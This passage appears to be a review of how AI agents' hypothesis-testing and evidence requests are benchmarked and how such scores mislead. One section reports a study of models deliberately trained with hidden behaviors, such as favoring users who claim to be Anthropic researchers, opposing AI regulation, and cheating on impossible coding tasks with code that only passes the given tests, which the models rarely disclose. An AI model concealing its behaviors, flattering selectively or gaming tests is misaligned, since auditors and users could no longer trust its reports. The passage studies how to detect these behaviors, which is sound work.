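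Kanke also found that an experiment can "succeed" without being very informative. Reviewers found the evidence inconclusive in 20% of sound experiments in which the predicted event occurred. Half of those in which it didn't occur were still informative, mostly because they counted against the hypothesis. In one case, four sets of proposals included a test of the same idea, and reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three of the tests required a difference of 5 points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed. An evaluator who rewarded passing would therefore teach agents to set low thresholds and propose safe experiments.

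Three language models made these judgments, and two of them were among the models being tested. The judges saw the results before rating each experiment's value. There was no human comparison. Each condition ran only once, so small differences between models mean little.

### Scoring a hypothesis or scoring an agent

Most of these studies score an agent, or one of its skills, rather than a hypothesis.

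| Study | Where the hypothesis comes from | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gogleva and colleagues | The agent | Diagnosis, rescue and choice of experiments, separately |
| Igoe and colleagues | The researchers | Belief in a fixed hypothesis, and choice of tests for it |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | The agent | Task success and patterns in the agent's reasoning |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | The agent, which need not state one | Speed in reaching a good result |
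| Kanke | The agent, with each proposal | Each experiment's result and value, and the agent's forecasts and rankings |

Kanke's scores are for individual proposals, each of which combines a hypothesis with an experiment, so a good hypothesis with a badly designed test will look poor. GPT-6 Luna's experiments were sound about as often as GPT-6.1 Sol's, but the evidence from them was informative only about half as often. The scores don't show whether this difference came from GPT-6 Luna's hypotheses or its experimental designs.

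The gene networks would be a good place to score hypotheses directly, using the explanation-swap design with the true fault and G008 as the competing explanations. The evaluator could then use the simulator to measure how often the next experiment would distinguish between the faults that still fit the evidence, without needing invented results or a panel of judges.

One condition should also include each fault's predictions. The models in the study could rarely work these out themselves, so being told the true fault might not help them choose a better experiment. If the true fault helps only when its predictions are included, the explanation is useful but the chooser can't turn it into a test.

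## Evidence requests in investigations, fault finding and audits of AI systems

When security analysts suspect a break-in, they mostly ask for records that already exist, such as a server's log from last Tuesday. Many detectives and software engineers do the same, whereas a blood test or gene experiment produces a new result. A requested record may have been deleted, or its owner may refuse to hand it over. Even a successful request takes somebody's time.

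Confirmation can also be harder to get. A patient's condition usually becomes clearer eventually, but investigators may never learn who was behind an intrusion. Benchmark builders mostly avoid this problem by creating cases whose answers they already know. They reconstruct an attack, break a piece of software, write a murder mystery or train a model to misbehave. They can work out in advance which evidence would support the right explanation, then check whether the agent asked for it.

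### Missing, unread and uncited records

*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 56 cyberattacks from published reports and generated 16.4 million log records, fewer than 0.07% of which belong to an attack. An agent starts with three leads, one from the attack and two from ordinary activity. It searches the logs, then writes a report that cites specific records.

For each thing the attacker did, the researchers listed the combinations of records that would establish it. For example, one record may show that a process with a certain number created a file, and another may show which program had that number. An agent needs both to identify the program that created the file. Any sufficient combination counts, so agents can use different records to establish the same action.

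The researchers applied this rule to the available logs, to the records the agent retrieved and to the records it cited. An action can therefore be missing from a report because the logs couldn't establish it, the agent never found the evidence, or the agent found it and left it out. Eleven models retrieved sufficient evidence for an average of 44.3% of the actions that the logs could establish, but cited sufficient evidence for only 25.0%. A good part of the problem was therefore in the writing, but an evaluator who read only the reports would blame the searches for all of the missing actions.

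Some versions of each case leave out part of the logs. When only the logs from individual computers remained, the share of recoverable actions with sufficient citations fell by just 1.6 percentage points. But 35.5% of the actions that agents had documented with the full logs no longer had sufficient citations, even though the remaining logs could still establish them. Newly documented actions offset most of these losses. Agents also failed to document some actions again when the supporting records were identical in both versions, so some of the losses may be ordinary variation between runs. An evaluator should repeat runs with the same logs before attributing the losses to missing logs.

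Removing logs is a mild form of refusal, because the agent gets a list of the available sources at the start, so it never has to decide whether to spend effort on a request that somebody might turn down.

### Detective cases and other puzzles

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, built AR-Bench from puzzles that a model can't solve without asking questions. The model normally has 25 rounds. In the detective cases, it questions one of five suspects each round to find a murderer. In the situation puzzles, it asks yes-or-no questions to explain a strange story, such as a letter dated a week after its writer's funeral. In the third task, it guesses a four-digit number with no repeated digits. The feedback after each guess gives how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number.

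Each detective case and situation puzzle comes with a list of key questions whose answers together reveal the truth. After each round, another language model judges which of these questions can be answered from the conversation so far. GPT-4o, the strongest of the eight models tested, covered 51.2% of the key questions in the detective cases and 44.0% in the situation puzzles. Undergraduates did much better. The models' progress slowed as the conversations went on, with their average score rising by 7.7% between rounds 5 and 10 but by only 2.5% between rounds 20 and 25.

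These models are old, but their mistakes are still instructive. The models often asked suspects broad questions, such as whether they had noticed anything unusual. In a case it solved, GPT-4o asked a suspect whether she had touched or moved the candlestick that killed the victim. A detective needs a hypothesis to ask that question, and the answer bears directly on that hypothesis.

Zhou and colleagues' score for number guessing gives a quarter of a point for each digit in the right place and an eighth for each correct digit in the wrong place. This rewards guesses that are close to the answer, even when they reveal less about it. A first guess with none of the right digits scores 0 but cuts the possible numbers from 5,040 to 360, a gain of 3.8 bits. A first guess with one correct digit in the wrong place scores 0.125 but leaves 1,440 possibilities, a gain of 1.8 bits. Expected information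 gain would be a better measure here, and a program could calculate it exactly.

The score for the final answer in situation puzzles has a worse fault. It measures how many characters the model's explanation shares with the reference, and *BALAR* (2026) points out that the reference's characters in random order can get full marks.

In AR-Bench, the detective can question suspects, who may give unhelpful or distracting answers, but can't ask for phone records or apply for a search warrant. The benchmark therefore doesn't test the requests that matter most in many legal investigations, or what a model would do if a court refused one.

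### AbductionBench

Salimi and colleagues built AbductionBench from 27 existing datasets, of which 21 are static, five interactive and one passive. The datasets cover ten domains, excluding law, and those based on detective stories are static. The researchers tested eight language models from the GPT, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen families.

The static results agree with the group's earlier survey that recognizing a good explanation is easier than producing one. On ART, models averaged 84.5% when they picked an explanation from a list and 38.2% when they wrote their own. Writing out the reasoning first helped on problems that required chaining facts together, but it often hurt when models had to propose a hypothesis.

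Scores were lowest when the evidence arrived over several turns.

| Task | Evidence delivery | Best model | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| VivaBench (diagnosis) | Interactive | 58% | 34% |
| Med-Inquire (diagnosis) | Interactive | 44% | 18% |
| DDXPlus (diagnosis from a list) | Interactive | 44% | 33% |
| MedQDx (diagnosis) | Interactive | 40% | 29% |
| Cloud-OpsBench (cloud faults) | Interactive | 10% | 3% |
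| AthenaBench (threat attribution) | Passive | 44% | 20% |

A language model judged whether each request in the interactive tasks was relevant. It had been given the correct answer, so it judged with hindsight. The share of relevant requests fell over the course of an episode for every model. It fell from 52% at the first step to 25% at the last measured step for Gemini-3.8-Flash, and from 37% to 18% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Part of this fall occurs because easy cases end early, so the later steps come mostly from cases in which the model was already struggling.

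About 35% of episodes opened with a relevant request, and these ended with the right answer 39.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the rest. A good first request may help, but a model's ability to analyze the case is also likely to improve both its requests and its answers.

These figures are rough. Salimi and colleagues used 50 cases per dataset and ran each interactive or passive episode once. A score of 10% is five cases out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%. They looked at random samples of the judge's decisions and revised its instructions, but didn't systematically check its accuracy. They also turned off the models' built-in reasoning for these tasks, or minimized it where they couldn't. Oddly, Gemma-4-E2B, a very small model, scored 44% on DDXPlus while Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 22%.

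### Naming the attacker

In the AthenaBench task, the model has to name the group responsible for malicious activity. Each case contains 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, such as the group's motives, its techniques and earlier incidents. The model receives them in a fixed order over four to six turns and names a group after each turn.

In 78.5% of the 400 episodes, the model named the same group every time. Only 79 of the 400 ended with the right group, so the model was wrong throughout in at least three quarters of the episodes where its answer never changed. Seven episodes went from a wrong first answer to a correct final one, and two went from correct to wrong. Changing answers more often didn't help by itself, since Qwen-3.5-2B did so in 48% of its episodes and never ended with the right group.

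Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on their first explanation. The models may instead have lacked the information to recognize the right group, in which case more evidence would have made little difference. An evaluator could distinguish these possibilities by giving a fresh copy of the model all the evidence at once. If the copy names the right group, the first explanation was keeping the original model from doing so.

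Since the models couldn't request anything, the task doesn't measure whether their hypotheses would have led them to useful records. Another AthenaBench task is closer to action: a model reads about an attack and recommends defensive measures. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) objects that this task's scenarios, mostly written by GPT models, are too technical for a first responder.

### Replaying a recorded fault

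The cloud-fault task, with its best score of 10%, comes from a benchmark that Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cloud-OpsBench*. It contains 754 faults in two applications, an online shop and a larger train-ticket service. Both run on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. Recreating a fault for every agent would be slow, and the same fault can look different each time. The researchers therefore record each fault once and replay it:

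1. **Break the system.** They introduce a fault into the running application and confirm that it causes the intended failure.
2. **Run the tools in advance.** Twelve diagnostic tools retrieve evidence such as logs, settings and source code. A program runs the tools on the components in that case and saves the outputs, an average of 599 per case for the shop and 1,708 for the ticket service.
3. **Describe the symptom.** The agent learns, for example, that payments are failing. It also gets lists of the components and fault types it can choose from.
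4. **Look up each request.** The agent picks a tool and a target, and receives the saved output. If nobody recorded that request, it gets an error or an empty result.

Replaying a recording of a real failure lets every agent see the same evidence, but each agent has to choose what to look at. The outputs are real, so no gatekeeper has to invent them. Replay would also suit the explanation-swap design, because an evaluator can stop an investigation anywhere and restart it with a different explanation. The main limitation is that an agent can't change anything. An engineer might restart a component to see whether the error goes away, but a recording shows the result only if somebody tried it at the time.

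*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) extracts the evidence once and gives it to every method being compared. This isolates how well each method reasons, but the methods can't choose which evidence to request.

Language models can score well above the 10% in AbductionBench. Qwen3.5-27B scored 2% there, but 72% on the shop and 56% on the ticket service in the original study. The gap is far too large to be chance. Turning off built-in reasoning may account for some of it. The answer format may also matter, since AbductionBench uses a judge to grade the fault type, while the original study has agents pick it from a list.

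### Locating a fault and patching it

To diagnose a fault, an engineer has to identify both the faulty component and the type of fault. Agents can get one right without the other. On the shop, GPT-5 named the right component in 86% of cases but the right component and fault type together in 68%. On the ticket service, Qwen3.5-Plus identified the fault type more often (79%) than the component (67%). A database failure there can cause errors in every service that uses the database, so an agent may blame the service that reported the error.

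Wang and colleagues also list the facts that would establish each diagnosis. Suppose the shop's currency service is unreachable because it sends traffic only to programs with a certain label, and the right program lacks it. The agent has to see that the service has no working destination, which label the service looks for, and which labels the program has. A single configuration file can supply the last two. An agent that sees only the first two can guess the fault correctly, but it hasn't checked that the labels don't match.

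| Model, on the online shop | Correct diagnosis | Complete evidence | Correct, incomplete evidence | Wrong, complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 33% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72% | 64% | 16% | 8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 55% | 9% | 22% |

GPT-5 mostly needed to look further before answering, while Qwen3-14B more often had the evidence and misread it. The researchers checked 100 correct diagnoses from three models, all with incomplete evidence. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing its source. In 22, the evidence was still ambiguous, and in the other five, the agent had established the fault in a valid way that the list didn't include.

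An agent may reasonably stop at a message that points to the fault if further evidence wouldn't change the repair, but some agents missed evidence that the repair needed. One correctly reported that a login service was using the wrong port to reach its database. It never looked up the right port, 3306, so an engineer would still have had to find it. Another correctly attributed a delay to the product catalog's code but never opened the code, where a line made the program wait three seconds.

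Patching means changing the system so that it works. Tests can check a patch, but passing them doesn't prove that the agent understood the fault. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that *AgentLens* examined coding agents' successful patches and found that between 0.5% and 23.2%, depending on the model, came from chaotic or unverified work. The models ranked differently by the quality of their work than by the tests they passed. The gene networks had a similar gap between rescue and diagnosis.

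Some evaluators score a written diagnosis by its similarity to a reference diagnosis. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) warns that this can hide partly wrong answers. "Wrong port in the login service" and "wrong port in the payment service" are nearly identical as text but would send an engineer to different services.

### Audits of models with planted behaviors

An auditor can ask an AI model about its own behavior, but the model may not answer truthfully. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. For example, some praise the work of anyone who claims to be an Anthropic researcher but give other people normal feedback. The models rarely disclose the planted behavior when asked.

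An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions each model and then makes ten guesses at the planted behavior. A run succeeds if any of the ten is right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The researchers then gave it one extra tool at a time, with 16 runs for each model and tool.

Some of the tools partly explain the model. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, breaks the model's internal activity into features that people can label. In one set of runs, the planted behavior was skepticism about regulating AI, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The investigator found this behavior in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator asked the model about AI policy and found that it was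 biased against regulation of AI in particular.

So a tool's explanation can lead an investigator to the right follow-up test. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case because it was a success, and the autoencoder gave little benefit overall. Even in this case, three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes out of 16, and two of them only collected more samples of the model's writing.

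Samples also led to a good test for the model that favored Anthropic researchers. One tool had the model write the user's side of conversations, and many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated users from different AI companies. The investigator found the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely with chat alone. None of the tools that look inside the model helped with this behavior.

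Across all the models, the best tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It wrote varied opening passages and had the model continue them. When the investigator had to write the passages itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and it never used the tool in two thirds of those runs.

The investigator often failed to turn useful information into a useful test. For example, one planted behavior was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic coding questions instead of checking for that kind of cheating. The agents working on gene networks had similar difficulty working out what a hypothesis predicts.

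Other tools misled the investigator. One changed the model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered model often reported faults it didn't have. The investigator pursued these reports, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. Giving the investigator summaries of earlier test conversations raised the number of runs in which it found a tendency to agree with users who were wrong from 17 to 41 out of 64. But the number in which it found a strong concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37, apparently because it relied on the summaries and asked far fewer questions of its own.

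Haiku 4.5 is a small, old model, and a stronger investigator might use the same tools better. AuditBench also has nothing like the irrelevant text in the explanation-swap design. Giving the investigator the autoencoder's output from a different model would show whether the explanation's content mattered or whether any list of features would have prompted a wider search.

The benefit also depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior. The tools helped most with models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it. With the hardest models, which had learned it from example conversations, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none did better by more than 2.1 percentage points.

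## How the scores mislead, and how to check them

AbductionBench's judge had the correct answer when it decided whether each request was relevant. This makes it easier to see which requests led toward the answer, but it also makes some good requests look irrelevant.

### Judging with hindsight

In the three-fault example, the best single test is test 2, which shows whether the fault is C. But the fault is C only 20% of the time, and in the other 80% of cases a judge who knows the answer may well call the test irrelevant because the machine didn't have that fault. Test 1 checks for A, which is the fault half the time. If the judge counts a test as relevant only when it checks for the actual fault, test 1 scores 50% and test 2 scores 20%, although test 2 is worth four times as much.

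Counting the hours saved on each machine avoids this bias, but the count is noisy. Test 2 saves 10 hours when the fault is C and nothing otherwise, because the engineer would have made the A/B repair anyway. The average saving over many machines is 2 hours, which is the test's value of information, but on most single machines the test looks useless.

Salimi and colleagues had a language model grade the steps in other models' written reasoning and told it to use hindsight: "a step that looked reasonable and was wrong is harmful, not neutral". By this standard, the model graded 72% of the steps behind correct answers as helpful, compared with 19% of those behind incorrect answers. They acknowledge that the gap partly restates which answers were correct.

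People have the same trouble, in two forms that *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) distinguishes. In hindsight bias, people who know an outcome overestimate how likely it was, which distorts the reference belief. For example, *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* warns that reviewers who know the final diagnosis will think it was more probable at the time than it was. In outcome bias, the outcome changes people's opinion of the decision itself, so the grade is distorted even when the probabilities are right.

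van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, measured outcome bias in 62 doctors who supervise trainees. Each doctor graded six written cases from 1 to 10. In one case, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. Some supervisors read that the patient recovered, and others that the patient got worse because of an undiagnosed clot. The rest of the text was identical. Across all the cases, the average grade was 6.26 with a good ending and 5.25 with a bad one. The pass mark is 6, so the ending alone turned an average pass into a fail. About 97% of the supervisors' comments were about the diagnostic process, so they at least appeared to be judging the process. Grading again after writing their feedback made no difference.

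Warning a judge about the bias may not help either. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied language models that could see an earlier score for the work they were judging. Neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the earlier score's influence in the one combination of model and task where they were tested. Judges can be misled even when they have checked the facts. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database. After seeing a false, unfavorable assessment from a supposed expert, it still marked the run as a failure, with a score of 0.70 instead of 0.99. Both papers concern misleading hints rather than correct answers, but a correct answer is presumably at least as hard to ignore.

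The safest remedy is therefore to withhold the answer from the judge. The judge should grade each step before reading its result, seeing only what the agent had seen by then, while a second judge grades the final answer. An evaluator who already has scores from a judge that saw the answer can borrow van Sassen and colleagues' design by giving the judge the same transcript with two different endings and checking whether the grades for the early steps change.

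Looking only at outcomes can also hide a missing step. Planting known errors is a good way to test any grader, and *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) did this with records of clinical agents' work. The benchmark's original grader caught 91% of the planted errors but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. A program that checked individual steps caught 71%, a majority vote of language models caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. In nine of the 587 unaltered runs that the original grader accepted, the agent was right to order nothing but had never looked up the laboratory result that would have justified this.

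### When a useful answer scores as a loss

Suppose the doctor at the clinic gives a virus a probability of 90% and carbon monoxide 10%, but the cause is carbon monoxide. The doctor asks whether the headaches ease when the patients leave the house. A yes would raise the probability of carbon monoxide to 50%, and a no would lower it to 2%. (These figures imply a one-in-six chance of a yes.) The patients say yes, which raises the entropy of the doctor's beliefs from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. An evaluator who scores questions by how much they reduce entropy would therefore give this useful question a score of −0.53 bits.

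One alternative is the divergence between the new belief and the old one:

*D* = Σ *p*′(*h*) log₂ [*p*′(*h*) / *p*(*h*)]

Here *p*(*h*) is the probability of a hypothesis before the answer and *p*′(*h*) its probability afterward. Divergence measures how far the belief moved, toward certainty or away from it, and is never negative. Another alternative is the change in log₂ of the probability given to the true hypothesis.

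| Answer | Chance | Fall in entropy | Divergence | Change for the truth, if carbon monoxide | Change for the truth, if a virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1/6 | −0.53 | 0.74 | +2.32 | −0.85 |
| No | 5/6 | +0.33 | 0.07 | −2.32 | +0.12 |

If the doctor's initial probabilities are right, all three measures average 0.18 bits over many such patients. This average is the question's expected information gain. The doctor deserves the same credit for asking the question whether a patient answers yes or no, so an evaluator who can calculate the expected gain should use it to score the choice of question.

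Sometimes nobody can calculate the expected gain, because nobody knows how beliefs would have changed if the answer had been different. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *CruxBench*, which uses prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. A model reads a market's question, such as whether items stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year, and writes a smaller question that should have an answer sooner. The score is the divergence between the average market price in the 24 hours before that answer and the average in the 24 hours after. Dai and colleagues prove that the fall in entropy and the divergence both equal the expected gain on average. They chose divergence partly because it varied less in 78 of 121 simulated settings.

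An average over many questions is a poor guide to any one of them. Another market was on whether the pop group NewJeans, which was in a dispute with its label, would perform again in 2025. One model's question was whether the label would announce new group activities by the end of November. Another model's question was almost the same but gave a music release, a fan event and a live performance as examples. The group announced its return on November 12. The resolver, the model that looks up the answers, counted this as a yes to the first question but not the second, so the first scored 0.50 bits and the second 0.0007. Dai and colleagues therefore use their scores to measure models, not single questions.

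Divergence is never negative, so noise alone can produce a positive score. In CruxBench, picking a random hour and measuring how far the price moved scores 0.007 bits on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits, only 0.009 more than random timing. Read without that baseline, its score is about 1.8 times what the model added.

Divergence also rewards movement in the wrong direction. When an agent goes from 50% to 90% confidence in a false hypothesis, it gains 0.53 bits by both divergence and entropy, while the log probability of the true hypothesis falls by 2.32 bits. Only this last measure shows that the agent moved away from the truth. Calculating it requires the correct answer, so it is better suited to scoring progress than to scoring the choice of test. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards search agents with a measure of this kind, which compares a model's confidence in the correct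 answer after reading the retrieved documents with its confidence after reading random ones. The paper calls this "information gain" but explains that it is not Shannon's quantity, so readers need to check which meaning a paper uses.

### Whose probabilities?

Suppose test 2 takes 0.6 hours. One evaluator assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to faults A, B and C, so the test saves an expected 2.0 hours and its net value is 1.4 hours. A second evaluator assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. The A/B repair then has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 hours, which is the most the test can save, so its net value is −0.1 hours. An explanation that persuades the engineer to run test 2 instead of starting the repair scores +1.4 with the first evaluator and −0.1 with the second.

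The break-even points are more informative than either score. At this cost, test 2 is worth running if the probability of C is between 6% and 88%. Two evaluators who put C at 15% and 30% can disagree about the score and still agree that the test was a good choice. If they put it at 4% and 8%, they should report that the case is too close to call.

The best source of a reference belief depends on the setting. For an artificial system, the program that generated the cases can supply exact frequencies. For real cases, hospital or repair records can supply the frequencies, provided they come from the same population as the benchmark. SDBench contains only difficult teaching cases, so probabilities from an ordinary clinic would penalize an agent for suspecting diseases that are rare in the clinic but common in SDBench. If no suitable records exist, several experts can give probabilities independently,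 before they see what any agent chose. The evaluator should keep their separate answers, because averaging them hides disagreement.

Markets have the advantage that the agents being tested don't control them. In CruxBench the median market price had a Brier score of 0.116, against 0.195 for the best model's forecasts (lower is better). But other news can move a price at the same time, and a price can move even when the new information isn't very useful. GPT-5.4 came third in CruxBench, yet telling other models the answers to its questions improved their forecasts only modestly. Dai and colleagues found that many of GPT-5.4's high-scoring questions were about public announcements rather than concrete actions.

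A language model can also supply the probabilities, but the evaluator should test it first. The classifier that Igoe and colleagues used as their reference belief gave extra weight to evidence presented first, which multiplied the odds by about 1.26. When they trained it on two biological fields and tested it on the third, it kept between 26% and 70% of its performance, depending on the field. Shuffling the evidence and trying a model from a different family would reveal some of these problems.

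The agent's own probabilities are the worst choice for comparing agents. An agent could claim 50% confidence before every test and 99% afterward, and score 0.92 bits each time. Its stated probabilities are still useful for checking whether its choices make sense given its beliefs.

Wherever the reference beliefs come from, evaluators should report results under at least two or three plausible ones. If the agents' ranking stays the same, readers don't need to decide which belief is right.

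### Gaming the score

An agent that orders every test will find all the useful ones. *ClinEnv* (2026), a benchmark based on health records, notes that its measure of how much information an agent obtains doesn't penalize asking for too much. Expected information gain has a similar weakness unless it accounts for the time or money a test takes. Suppose the engineer can strip the machine down completely, which takes three hours and always identifies the fault. This test yields all 1.485 bits, more than test 1 or test 2. But it can't save more than the 2 hours that test 2 saves, so its net value is −1 hour.

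Vague hypotheses are harder to detect. "Something is wrong with the controls" might fit faults A, B and C, and almost any test would seem relevant to it. In the NewJeans market, one model's question was only whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans. A yes could have meant a return or a final split, but the question scored 0.50 bits, the same as a much more specific one about formal talks, because both were answered on the same day.

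One remedy is to make the agent state how probable each result is under its hypothesis before it runs the test. A hypothesis that fits every result equally well then gets no credit, whichever result occurs. The explanation swap also helps somewhat, because a vague explanation that doesn't change the engineer's choice scores zero. Evaluators should also score unanswerable questions as zero, as Dai and colleagues do, instead of dropping them. Only 86% of Llama 3.3 70B's questions were answerable, and dropping the rest would have raised its score from 0.010 to about 0.012 bits.

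Information shouldn't be the only thing rewarded, either. *InfoPO* (2026) proves that an agent needs a minimum amount of information to succeed at a given rate. By its formula, an agent needs at least 1.37 bits to pick the right one of four equally likely goals 90% of the time. But an agent can gather that much and still choose badly.

Limits on testing bring distortions of their own:

- **Budgets** stop an agent from ordering everything, but they change which step is best. The engineer's best first test, for example, depends on whether there is time for a second.
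- **Prices** let the agent decide when to stop, but they may be wrong. Nori and colleagues matched over 98% of requested tests to billing codes and still describe their totals as inexact. *GraphDx* (2026) had a language model estimate the price of every test. If test 2 really takes one hour and the model guesses 1.7, test 1 wrongly becomes the better single test.
- **Penalties for unnecessary tests** can bring hindsight back. *ClinEnv* counts a laboratory test as wasted spending if the patient's record doesn't support it. A sensible test for a dangerous condition that the patient turned out not to have could therefore count as waste.

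Prices are usually the best of the three when they come from an independent source and the evaluator tries a range of them. Reporting cost separately from accuracy also lets readers apply their own prices.

### How much fifty cases can show

GPT-5.6-Luna diagnosed 40% of 50 cases correctly on MedQDx, one of AbductionBench's interactive tasks. The 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.14

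so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 cases.

Qwen-3.5-27B scored 32% on the same task, 8 points below GPT-5.6-Luna. If the two models had been tested on different cases, the margin of error on that difference would be about 19 points. They were tested on the same cases, so an evaluator can reduce the margin by comparing them case by case. Cases that both models got right, or both got wrong, don't favor either one. If GPT-5.6-Luna alone was right in five cases and Qwen alone in one, the margin would fall to about 9 points, although a five-to-one split is still weak evidence. If the split was 12 to 8, the difference would still be 8 points, but the margin would be about 17. Comparing case by case helps most when the models tend to fail on the same cases.

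CruxBench shows the benefit of a paired test with real data. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95% interval, 0.007 to 0.020 bits, overlapped the random baseline's, 0.006 to 0.009, but a paired test on the same 293 questions found a significant difference. However, Dai and colleagues ran eight such tests without correcting for their number. If no model were better than random and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be about one in three. With the simplest correction, the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 would no longer be significant.

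Repeated runs reduce only the variation between runs of the same case. Suppose half of the variance in a 40% score comes from differences between cases and half from chance within each case. Running 50 cases four times each, instead of once, reduces the margin of error from 14 points to 11. An evaluator who treats the results as 200 separate cases will wrongly report 7 points. Adding new cases therefore usually helps more than repeating runs, unless the agent is very erratic.

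A published "±" may also leave out the differences between cases. On ART's single-choice task, Salimi and colleagues report 88.0 ± 0.0 for GPT-5.6-Luna. The zero means three runs on the same 50 cases had the same accuracy. A different 50 cases could easily have changed the score by several points, since the margin of error from using only 50 cases is about 9 points.

### Why late steps look worse

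Suppose an agent investigates 60 easy cases and 40 hard ones. In the easy cases, 60% of its requests are relevant and it finishes after three steps. In the hard cases, 20% are relevant and it continues for ten steps. The average across cases is 44% at step 1 but drops to 20% at step 4 because only the hard cases remain, even though the agent's requests did not get worse within any case.

AbductionBench's decline in relevant requests has this problem. Salimi and colleagues plot a step only if at least 30 of a model's episodes reached it, which removes the noisiest points but still compares different sets of cases. A fairer graph would follow the same episodes throughout, for example by plotting the first ten steps of every episode that lasted at least ten. If relevance still falls, the agent's requests are getting less relevant within those episodes. The graph would leave out shorter episodes,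 so it needs a label saying which ones it includes.

Comparisons of successful and failed runs have a similar weakness. *CIGPO* (2026), which trains agents to read evidence over several turns, reports an average total information gain of 4.06 for runs with correct answers and 2.10 for runs with wrong answers in a valid format. It cautions that the higher figure may reflect easier questions. Running each question several times and comparing successful and failed runs on the same question would remove this difference in difficulty.

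### A checklist for reading a published score

1. Did the judge know the answer, or the test's result, when it graded the step?
2. Has anyone planted errors to see whether the grader catches them?
3. Does "information gain" mean the expected gain, the fall in entropy, the divergence, or the change in the truth's probability?
4. Who supplied the reference belief, and does the ranking survive another plausible one?
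5. What would an agent score by ordering everything, choosing at random, or doing nothing?
6. Where did the test prices come from, and can readers see cost and accuracy separately?
7. How many different cases are there, did every agent face the same ones, and does the margin of error reflect differences between cases?
8. Do the figures for early and late steps come from the same episodes?
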